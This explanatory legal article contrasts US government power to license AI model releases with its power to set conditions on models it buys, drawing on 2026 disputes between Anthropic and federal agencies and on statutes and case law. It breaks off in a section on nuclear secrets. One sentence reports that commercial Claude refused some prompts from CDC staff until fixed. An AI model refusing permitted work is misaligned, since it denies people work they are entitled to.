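# Government power to license AI model releases and to set conditions on the models it buys

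## The government as regulator and as customer

The United States government can control an artificial intelligence (AI) model either as a regulator, by forbidding a company to offer it without official permission, or as a customer, by refusing to buy it unless the company accepts its terms. The basic legal question is whether the government may stop a company from selling an AI model to the public or may only decline to buy it. In 2026 officials used both kinds of power against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

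The government can more easily decline to buy a model than stop its sale to everyone else. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon in August, but she wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Congress has passed no statute requiring a company to get a license before releasing a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at least as capable as the most advanced ones then available. In an alert on the executive order that President Trump signed in June, the consultancy EY judged that mandatory "preclearance" would likely need legislation, except where it concerns procurement policy, the government's rules for its own buying. That exception is large because nearly all the companies that build frontier models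 want federal business.

### How a frontier model reaches its users

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company releases a model when it makes the model available to people outside the company, which it can do in two ways.

A model developer can publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass copies on. Small models need little equipment. In November 2026 a software developer described running Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with about 27 billion weights, on a laptop (Willison, 2026). The largest models need racks of specialised chips. The publisher cannot recall copies that others already hold, so a government that wants to prevent a release has to act before the upload.

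The company can also keep the weights on servers it controls and sell access over the internet, through a chat application or an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. It can then watch for misuse, refuse requests, cut off a customer or switch the model off entirely. Anthropic received a letter from the government at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, and announced the same day that it was disabling two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The letter covered only access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic concluded that it could not comply without a complete shutdown. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Regulators have more time to act on a hosted model than on published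 weights, because an order can still take effect after the launch.

Developers can also release models in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic offered a Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work under Project Glasswing. The district court found that the company had briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company had access.

### How a model reaches a federal agency

The simplest way for the government to buy an AI model is to contract directly with its developer. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, announced a deal to supply all three branches of government. Other developers have similar arrangements. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI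 companies to put their systems on its classified networks, as the White House noted in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

An agency can also use a model through a cloud platform that another company runs. Pentagon staff have used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through Anthropic's partner platforms since March 2025. Cloud services for agencies go through a security review under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), and Claude passed at the highest level for unclassified work in June 2025.

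Government requirements are hardest to trace when they reach a developer through other contractors. A defense contractor may build Claude into a product, or use Claude to make the product, and sell the result to the government. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, adds resellers, managed services and the tools that contractors use internally. She points out that a developer may face the government's requirements through its own customers without ever signing a government contract.

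A developer's control over a model the government uses depends on the version and where it runs. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of their prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Anthropic has much less control on Pentagon systems than on its own servers. According to the evidence before Lin, after delivering a model the company cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, it has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before use. Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare only through contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing.

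### Where federal power comes from

Congress makes federal law by passing statutes, and agencies carry them out. Where a statute is broad, agencies often fill in the detail with regulations, which bind the public as long as they stay within the statute. An agency has no general power to govern beyond what statutes authorize. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how agencies work, it may impose a sanction or issue an order only "within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law".

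The president directs federal agencies, often through written instructions called executive orders. Presidential instructions take effect quickly within the executive branch, and they don't have to be executive orders. On February 27, 2026, Trump wrote on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and agencies began to comply the same day.

An executive order can bind private companies only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held that he could not, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that authority. An order telling AI companies to hold back their models would face the same objection unless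 a statute authorized it.

*Youngstown* helps a company less when the president is telling his own agencies what to use. Anthropic relied on the case to challenge the February directive, but Lin held that the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She ruled against the government on other grounds, including free speech.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is a fairly typical executive order. Trump cited "the Constitution and the laws" as the source of his authority but no particular statute. He gave cabinet secretaries tasks and deadlines, and one task was to design a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The closing section preserves the authority agencies already have by law. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used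 one such authority, export control.

Officials can also ask AI companies for commitments. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord, without the involvement of Congress. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

### Licenses, contract clauses and judicial review

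A license is official permission to do something that is unlawful without it, such as driving a car or practising medicine. Anyone who goes ahead without one risks a fine or prosecution. A license requirement for AI releases would make it unlawful to offer a model to anybody until an agency had approved it.

A contract clause binds a buyer and a seller because they agreed to it, and the usual penalty for a breach is lost payment, damages or the end of the contract. Clauses can restrict either side. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract through which it buys AI services, so that suppliers could not add restrictions. Anthropic's two prohibitions were also contract terms, but they restricted the customer. The provision and the prohibitions were incompatible, and the negotiation over them led to the Pentagon's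 exclusion of the company.

Tillipman, who specialises in procurement law, doubts that AI companies can respond to government terms as they would in an ordinary market, by finding another buyer. The government is at once "the largest buyer, the rule writer, and the gatekeeper to federal business". Officials write the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchases, and can require a main contractor to pass a clause on to its subcontractors. The Energy Department already does this with a 2026 clause on political neutrality in AI, which applies to subcontractors at every tier. A purchase condition can therefore bind firms that never dealt with the government themselves, though each can still give up the work and lose the income.

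Judicial review lets a person or company harmed by an agency's decision challenge it in court. The judge considers whether a statute allowed the decision and whether the agency followed the required steps, gave reasons that fit the evidence and respected the Constitution. The judge does not decide whether the policy was wise. Courts overturn a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for instance, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that its own evidence contradicts. A judge who rules against the agency can cancel the decision, send it back for the agency to reconsider, or issue an injunction that forbids officials to carry it out.

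A company usually has to wait for an agency's final decision before it can sue. Lin ruled for five agencies, including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, on one of Anthropic's claims because the company had not shown that they had gone beyond preliminary steps. The statute at issue can also determine which court hears the case. The Pentagon had relied on two statutes to exclude Anthropic, so the company filed in two courts on the same day in March, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The courts reached opposite results. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, but Lin's ruling remained in effect, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the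 appeal was still open in November.

### The events of 2026

Both powers, and the voluntary arrangements between them, came into use within eight months:

- **February 27 to March 4:** Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designates the company a supply chain risk.
- **June 2:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary review of frontier models.
- **June 12:** The Commerce Department sends its export control letter, and Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
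- **June 30:** The Commerce Department lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces that it will begin restoring access the next day.
- **August 27:** Judge Lin rules for Anthropic in California.
- **September 25:** The appeals court in Washington rules for the Pentagon.
- **September 29:** Trump and six AI companies sign the White House Accord.

### Why the difference matters

A developer that cannot get a license cannot sell its model in the market the license covers, whereas one that refuses a purchase condition loses only the government's business. The government can increase that loss by doing more than refusing to buy. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense. Anthropic told the district court, without contradiction, that the Pentagon's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they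 came back into force. Developers do not necessarily oppose a licensing power. In its June statement, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that it does so through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

An agency that wants to block a release needs a statute that permits it and must be ready to defend its use of that statute in court. It can set purchasing conditions more quickly, because a contracting officer can write them into the next solicitation without waiting for Congress. But these conditions apply only to what the government buys, so a model that fails the government's test can still be sold to hospitals, banks and everyone else. And if an agency sets terms that no good supplier will accept, it has to do without the product.

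The difference also affects people who never deal with the government. Consumers could still use Claude after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, but the June letter took away Fable 5, which Anthropic described as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The two powers also differ in how much outsiders can find out. Congress debates a licensing statute in public, whereas purchase terms are spread across thousands of solicitations and contracts, and Tillipman warns that the public may see only fragments of them. Regulation can also be opaque. According to Anthropic, the June letter contained no specific details of the security concern behind it.

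## How to tell a release license from a condition of purchase

A release license is government permission that is legally required to offer a model to anyone. A purchase condition is a term that a supplier must accept, or a standard that its product must meet, to sell to the government.

Officials may call a license something else. The Administrative Procedure Act's definition covers certificates, approvals, registrations and any "other form of permission". Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, reduce a permit to six elements: an administrative act, under a statute, by which an agency uses its discretion to grant permission for something the statute otherwise forbids, subject to review by a court. A "safety certificate" would be a license if a developer had to obtain it before launching a model, but a purchase condition if the developer needed it only to bid for Pentagon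 work.

Agencies can also reward a feature without requiring it. Tillipman distinguishes a floor, which a vendor must meet to be eligible for a contract, from a discriminator, which improves a vendor's score against other bidders. Only the floor is a purchase condition in the strict sense, since a vendor can win without the discriminator. But she warns that agencies can later turn a preference into a minimum requirement.

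### Five questions

| Question | Release license | Purchase condition |
|---|---|---|
| What act triggers the rule? | Releasing the model | Selling to the government |
| What holds if the government says nothing? | The company may not release | The company may sell to everyone else |
| What happens to a company that refuses? | It faces a penalty if it releases anyway | It loses the contract |
| Which products and customers does the rule reach? | Every model and user the law covers | The product the government buys, for its own use |
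| What source of law does the rule need? | A statute that forbids unlicensed release | Authority to buy and to set contract terms |

Whether a developer may launch a model when the agency stays silent depends on how Congress designs the license. Under what Biber and Ruhl call a specific permit, an activity is prohibited until the agency approves it. Under a general permit, the agency allows a class of activity in advance and can withdraw its approval. Some general permits require only that a company tell the agency what it plans to do, and the company may then go ahead unless the agency moves to stop it. An AI statute could work the same way. A rule that lets developers launch after hearing nothing could therefore still be a license, because the agency might still have the power to block the launch.

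A signed contract does not prove that a rule is a purchase condition. The Port of Los Angeles required trucking companies to sign an agreement before they could carry cargo there. The agreement required them to display a phone number for complaints on each truck and submit a plan for off-street parking. The port enforced this by making it a crime for cargo terminal operators to admit trucks from companies that had not signed, punishable by a fine of up to $500 or six months in prison. A federal statute bars states and cities from imposing certain trucking rules that have "the force and effect of law", but the port argued that its agreement was an ordinary business contract.

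The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *American Trucking Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2013). It accepted that the port might have had the same commercial motives as a private company, but held that the motive did not matter because the port had used "the hammer of the criminal law". A federal AI contract that vendors had to sign or face prosecution would be regulation for the same reason. The Court held that a government must give up such coercion to count as an ordinary contracting party, but did not hold that doing so is always enough.

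### When courts treat buying as regulation

The nearest general test comes from cases about states, and it applies to federal AI purchases only by analogy. The cases concern pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The National Labor Relations Act left states little room to regulate disputes between employers and unions. But states also hire contractors and buy goods, so courts had to decide when a state was regulating labor relations and when it was only managing its own purchases.

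In *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state purchasing ban was "tantamount to regulation" and that federal law overrode it. Wisconsin automatically refused, for three years, to buy from any company that had broken the federal labor law in three separate cases within five years. Gould was on the list because of the conduct of divisions that were outside Wisconsin and that it no longer owned. The state also stopped buying other companies' products if they contained Gould components. Wisconsin argued that it was only choosing how to spend its money, but the Court called that "a distinction without a difference, at least in this case". The state had conceded that it wanted to deter labor violations, and the Court could find no other credible purpose for the ban.

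Seven years later, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled the other way in *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993). A court had ordered a Massachusetts agency to clean up Boston Harbor, with no allowance for strikes. The work was expected to cost $6.1 billion over ten years. The agency's project manager negotiated an agreement with the building unions that included a ten-year promise not to strike, and every contractor and subcontractor had to accept the agreement. An association of nonunion employers sued, but the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted as a buyer because it wanted the work done quickly and cheaply, it had imposed a term that a private owner could lawfully have imposed, and the term applied to one job.

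The justices explained the difference with an example about taxis. In an earlier case, Los Angeles had refused to renew a taxi company's operating license unless the company settled a strike, and the Court had held that federal labor law barred this. If the city had instead been paying the company to drive city employees, it could probably have warned that it would hire someone else unless service resumed by a deadline. The city would have wanted the strike to end in both cases, but losing the license would stop the company from running taxis for anyone, while losing the city's business would still let it carry other passengers.

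Under *Gould* and *Boston Harbor*, a judge would consider whether a term concerns the performance of the contract or the supplier's conduct elsewhere, and whether the government is trying to get a job done or to set policy. *South-Central Timber Development v. Wunnicke* (1984) adds a limit on how far a term may extend. Alaska sold timber from state land on condition that the buyer partly process it in Alaska, though the state did no processing itself. Four justices reasoned that a state may set terms in the market where it trades but may not use them to regulate a different market. Their opinion is weaker authority than the two labor cases, because it lacked a majority and concerned the constitutional limits on state interference with commerce, but it bears directly on a buyer that wants to control products it is not buying.

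The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has also applied the labor test to presidents. In 1995, President Clinton ordered agencies not to contract with employers that permanently replaced lawful strikers. The court struck down the order in *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996) because it conflicted with the labor statute. When the government asked for a rehearing, the court contrasted a general change in policy with a one-time effort to protect a particular contract.

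A purchase rule that counts as regulation can still be lawful. President George W. Bush required contractors to post notices telling workers about their right not to join a union. In *UAW–Labor Employment and Training Corporation v. Chao* (2003), the D.C. Circuit called this requirement regulatory because it applied to government purchasing generally, but upheld it because it did not conflict with the labor statute. Someone who used these cases to challenge an AI purchase condition would also have to identify a federal law that the condition conflicted with. The court qualified its reasoning with the phrase "at least in labor law", so another judge could decline to extend it to AI.

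### Six invented cases

*(a) An agency wants 30 days to test the version of a model it is buying.* This is a purchase condition by all five questions. The vendor can release the model to the public without waiting for the tests, and if it refuses them, it loses one sale. A bank might ask for the same trial before buying. The term covers a single purchase, as the Boston agreement did, and helps the agency find out whether the product works.

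*(b) The agency wants 30 days with every model that the vendor offers to anyone.* This is still a purchase condition in form, because the vendor can escape it by giving up the contract. It is hard to classify because the agency is using one purchase to control products that it is not buying. If the vendor must submit each model before release, it has to hold every new product back for a month. If the agency must also sign off, the wait can be longer when testers fall behind, and a vendor that wants to keep the contract cannot release the model until the agency answers, just as under a specific permit. If the vendor may release first and submit the model afterwards, most of that effect disappears.

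A judge following *Gould* would ask how the other models relate to the agency's work. The agency could answer that they share weights or security systems with the model it is buying, so a flaw in one is evidence about the rest. That answer would be much less convincing for a product that has a different design and that no official will use.

*(c) The agency refuses contractors who use untested models anywhere in their business.* A company that makes aircraft parts for the government and uses an untested chatbot to answer payroll questions would have to drop the chatbot or lose its federal work. For the parts maker, this is a purchase condition. But the chatbot's developer, which has no government contract to lose and may never have sought one, will lose customers unless it submits to testing.

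Such a rule, which covers contractors' entire businesses, could reach a large part of the economy. Federal contractors and subcontractors employed about 26 million people in 1993, or 22 percent of the labor force, according to figures the D.C. Circuit cited in *Reich*. Those figures are old and include many workers who would never have used an AI model. Of the six cases, this one most resembles *Gould*, in which Wisconsin also looked beyond the work it was paying for and refused goods containing a blacklisted supplier's parts. Hegseth's instruction that military contractors end all commercial dealings with Anthropic was similarly broad. The agency could bring its rule much closer to ordinary purchasing by limiting it to models that contractors use to perform the contract.

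*(d) A company needs a license only to serve foreign users, but it cannot tell who is foreign.* This is a license, since serving a foreign user without permission would break the law even if the company gave up its government contracts. It is not a release license as defined above, because the company may still lawfully offer the model to Americans. The rule legally covers only foreign users, but in practice it may make the model unavailable to everyone. The company has to identify its users, get permission to serve the foreign ones, or shut the model down. Anthropic shut down two models in June for this reason.

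The effect of such a rule depends partly on the company's own systems. A vendor that already checked its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans under the same order. If officials relied on an export statute, the company could argue that they had used it to stop domestic sales, which the statute did not authorize. The officials could reply that they had left domestic sales alone and that the company chose to end them.

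*(e) An official asks a company to delay a release and cites no law.* This is neither a license nor a purchase condition, because no law forbids the release and the official has not made a contract depend on the delay. But if the official also awards contracts or can order export controls, the request may work as a threat even if nobody mentions those powers. The company has to guess how the official would react to a refusal. If it complies, it may have no formal order to challenge in court.

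Critics use "de facto licensing" to describe companies waiting for government approval that no law requires. Judging whether a request amounts to that requires knowing whether the official tied it to a consequence and what happened to companies that declined. If an agency retaliated by cancelling a contract or restricting exports, it would need a separate legal basis for that action, and the company could challenge it.

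*(f) A developer publishes a model's weights free of charge.* The government has no sale to attach terms to. An agency can decline to use the model, but that gives the developer little reason to change its plans. A release license could cover the publication, because the duty to get permission would not depend on whether anyone paid. Trump's June order disclaimed any mandatory licensing regime for publishing a model as well as for releasing or distributing one, as Tillipman notes. The government could still put indirect pressure on a developer that sold it something else, or refuse contractors who used the free weights, but it would then need a rule like the one in (b) or (c), with the same difficulties.

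### Whether a large buyer regulates by buying

Some judges and scholars think the distinction is artificial. A large enough buyer can get what it wants from suppliers without legal compulsion, since a company that depends on the government's business has little use for its legal right to refuse. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in the Alaska timber case, called the line between a state as market participant and as regulator "both artificial and unconvincing". Justice Stephen Breyer dissented in *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), which concerned California's limits on spending state money to influence union organizing. According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion Recap*, he called the divide a "false dichotomy" because a state can decide how its money is used without either regulating the labor market or taking part in it.

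Both dissenters wanted to leave states freer to set terms on their own property or money. Tillipman starts from a similar observation but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She argues that agencies could require testing of models sold to the federal government without ever adopting a formal license. Because purchasing can have the same effect as regulation, she thinks it should receive more public scrutiny.

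A developer that releases a model without a required license breaks the law, while one that turns down a purchase condition does not. In *Boston Harbor* the Court noted that contractors who disliked the labor agreement could change their practices to win the work or look for other buyers. Refusing may be expensive, but a company can do it without the government's permission. The expense depends on how much the developer relies on federal revenue and on whether private customers adopt the government's terms too.

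This reply shows that a purchase condition is not a license, but such a condition can still be regulation. The Supreme Court treated Wisconsin's three-year ban on state purchases from Gould Inc. as regulation, even though the company remained free to sell to private customers. The reply is also weaker for the developer in (c), because that developer has no government contract to turn down and its customers make the choice for it.

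## Which existing laws could let the executive stop a release

No federal statute expressly requires permission to release an AI model, so an official who wanted to stop a release would have to find the power in a law that Congress passed for another purpose.

In September 2026, Trump said that existing laws were enough to regulate and prosecute AI companies (KSL, *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*). He pointed to the Defense Production Act and national security statutes (Phillips 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*), but experts warned that nobody had tested these tools on a frontier model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025) had concluded that no agency could restrict the publication of weights or access to a hosted model without a new statute.

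Export control law comes closest to a license requirement, but it covers the transfer of technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department used it against Anthropic in June. Trump's June executive order created no licensing power, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

### What *Youngstown* requires

In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court found that President Truman had no authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize the steel mills in 1952, although statutes on seizure existed. The Defense Production Act then contained a procedure for requisitioning property, but Truman's lawyers called it too cumbersome for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also voted down a general power to seize plants during labor disputes.

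Judges often rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson wrote that a president has the most power when Congress has authorized the action and the least when he acts against Congress's wishes. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the result is uncertain and depends heavily on the circumstances.

Under Jackson's framework, the president's power to ban an AI release would be strongest if a statute clearly covered the ban. Without such a statute, the developer and the government would dispute what Congress's inaction means. Members have proposed new powers, including a July 2026 bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous AI systems (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). A developer could argue that such a bill would be unnecessary if the president already had the power. The government could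 answer that an unpassed bill is much weaker evidence than the 1947 vote, in which Congress considered seizure and rejected it.

### How courts read old statutes

For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent with the agency's earlier positions. If an agency first claimed in 2026 that a law from the 1950s covered AI models, its view would be weak on consistency. *Loper Bright* matters less where Congress expressly gave officials discretion, because judges then decide only the limits of that discretion.

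The major questions doctrine makes it harder still to use an old law for a large new purpose. Courts applying it expect Congress to have granted extraordinary power clearly, not in vague words. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency to base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency chose a system that included moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly authorized the agency to make a decision of that size.

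Chief Justice John Roberts listed similar cases in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court's decision on emergency tariffs. A power to ensure safe working conditions did not authorize a vaccine mandate for 84 million people, and a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not authorize cancelling $430 billion of debt. In each case, the policy could have fit the dictionary meaning of the statute's words.

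Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that federal approval of AI models would raise a major question, and they point to private AI investment of more than $100 billion in 2024. Their argument is convincing for a rule that covers every frontier developer, but it is less clear that an order holding back one model for a month would raise a major question. The Supreme Court has never said how much economic or political significance is enough, as the law firm Venable (2026) notes, or whether the major questions doctrine is a strict requirement of clear wording or one aid to interpretation. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Court's recent decisions have left the government a narrow path to regulating models with published weights.

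### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for purposes as different as producing missiles and delivering baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026) argues that the law has become a general tool of presidential intervention in the economy. Presidents have mostly used it to get more of something or to get it sooner.

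The Defense Production Act lets the president order a company to accept defense contracts and fill them before its other orders. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. A president who wanted to stop a release could argue that allocating a model includes reserving it for the government. But before he can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting normal supply. Mark and Scher point out that it is hard to call model weights scarce, since anyone who has them can copy them.

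Computer chips are a better fit. Mark and Scher write that, on a generous reading, the president could require cloud companies to give priority to customers the government has vetted, or to refuse unvetted ones. Such an order could slow the release of a hosted model that needs a lot of computing power, but it would do little to stop a developer who is ready to upload the weights of a finished model.

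The original Defense Production Act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The current Act is better suited to compelling supply than to stopping a release. When Hegseth reportedly threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026, he wanted the Pentagon to have Claude on his terms. Two senators condemned that use in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*.

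The government can also use the DPA to demand information from industry. President Biden relied on this power in his October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered the start of the scheme the following January. In a brief for the Mercatus Center, Ashley Mehra objected that Biden had stretched the Act, because disclosure rules had little to do with boosting production or acquiring goods. No court settled the point because nobody challenged the order before Trump revoked it in January 2025.

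A developer that submitted its report under Biden's order was free to release the model, but the report could have given officials time to stop the release under another law.

Most of the DPA is temporary, including the priority orders and the survey power. These parts lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress later extended them to September 30, 2026. Phillips reported that the expiry date had moved to December by mid-September. A pending bill would extend the Act by five years and change some of its provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

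### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most American economic sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. He may then control transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". He may "prevent or prohibit" these transactions through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise". No other statute in this section gives the president such explicit power to forbid and license transactions.

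The requirement of a foreign interest is the main obstacle to a domestic ban. If an American company sells access to an American customer, officials have to find a foreign property interest in the sale. They could point to the developer's foreign shareholders, and the word "any" supports that reading. But nearly every large American company has foreign shareholders, so the same reading would let the president control most of the economy by declaring an emergency. A court applying the major questions doctrine would want much clearer statutory language for a power that broad.

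An order about foreign customers has a stronger legal basis. Treasury Department sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. Such an order could lead a developer to withdraw the model from Americans as well, as happened in June under export law.

IEEPA also has an exemption for information, the Berman Amendment, which Congress added in 1988 and broadened in 1994. It bars the president from using the statute to restrict, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films and photographs. The exemption excludes some material that is subject to export controls under other laws.

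Whether an AI model counts as informational material is unsettled. A chatbot's answer looks like a publication because it is text that people read. Weights are harder to classify because they are a digital file that people use to run a machine and don't read. The company Legion Legaltech raised the exemption for informational material in a lawsuit over the June letter, although that letter was based on export law.

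A 2020 ruling on TikTok gives developers some support. Trump had tried to use IEEPA to remove the Chinese-owned video app from American app stores. A federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked the ban because it would indirectly restrict the videos and messages that users exchanged. An AI developer could make the same argument about restricting the text its model produces. The government would probably reply that TikTok carried material people had made, while a model generates its output on demand and can also carry out tasks. The *Harvard Law Review* essay treats IEEPA as an even weaker basis for the June restrictions than the export rules, partly because of the exemption.

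### What the tariff ruling means for a release ban

The Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources* on February 20, 2026, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the statute to impose tariffs, including a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson agreed with the result. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

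All six justices in the majority agreed that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the government could not point to another statute in which "regulate" included that power. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, while Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough.

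A president who wanted to ban a release under IEEPA could use part of the majority's reasoning against tariffs. The majority described tariffs as "different in kind, not degree" from the statute's other powers, and a ban, unlike a tariff, raises no money. The statute also includes the word "prohibit", and Roberts gave the prohibition of transactions as an example of what it allows. A challenger therefore could not defeat a ban just by repeating the argument against tariffs.

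Roberts's reasons for applying the major questions doctrine are less helpful to the president. He gave weight to the fact that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. An order to keep an American company's model from American users would be similarly new and could also have very large economic effects. Somin (2026), in *The President Doesn't Have Unlimited Power to Impose Import Bans*, argues that most of the legal limits on tariffs also apply to import bans. If he is right, the president would still have to show that Congress meant to allow a ban on such a scale, even though IEEPA explicitly uses the word "prohibit".

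The government had asked the Court to exempt emergency laws and foreign affairs from the doctrine. Roberts rejected both exemptions, but he was more cautious on foreign affairs, where he relied on Congress's exclusive power over peacetime tariffs and accepted that Congress may give the president "substantial authority and flexibility" on national security. Officials could cite that passage to defend an order about foreign access to a model, though it would help them less in defending a ban on sales to Americans.

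The justices might also vote differently. Gorsuch complained in a separate opinion that the three justices who avoided the doctrine had read other broad statutes generously in earlier cases, including the student loan case. The three dissenters would have given the president more discretion in foreign affairs. A short, well-documented order against foreign access might therefore win votes from both groups. An order that reached only domestic customers would first have to meet the requirement of a foreign interest.

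### Foreign technology under Executive Order 13873

In 2019 Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to declare an emergency over foreign adversaries that exploit weaknesses in American information technology. His Executive Order 13873 lets the Commerce Department block transactions involving technology from companies that such an adversary controls. In 2024 the department used this power to stop Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling its antivirus software in the United States.

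The same rules might let the department stop a Chinese company from selling access to its model in the United States. They would do little about published weights that Americans had already downloaded. Because the order relies on IEEPA, the Berman Amendment still applies.

The order would be hard to use against Anthropic or OpenAI. As the *Harvard Law Review* essay points out, Trump designed it for imports, and officials who use it have to identify a foreign adversary. They would need to show that an adversary controlled the American developer or supplied the technology. The risk that a foreign government might misuse an American model would not be enough.

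### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Unlike the emergency statutes, this law plainly covers sales by American companies to Americans. The FTC can ask a court for an injunction when it believes a company is "about to violate" the law, so it could in principle act before a launch.

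The FTC would have to prove its case one model at a time. If the worst danger is that criminals will use a model for cyberattacks, the FTC would have to connect their crimes to the developer's conduct. It would also have to show that the harm outweighs the model's value to everyone else. The FTC might manage this if a developer knew its safeguards had failed and released the model anyway, but it would have much more trouble if the model was simply very capable.

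In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, from offering a service for generating customer reviews, on the theory that people would use it to write fake ones. The FTC set that order aside in December 2025. A general rule requiring every developer to get FTC approval would go well beyond the Rytr order and would almost certainly raise a major question.

### Nuclear secrets and patent applications

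Ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials cannot use it to declare a private company's model secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning that the law restricts it from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out.

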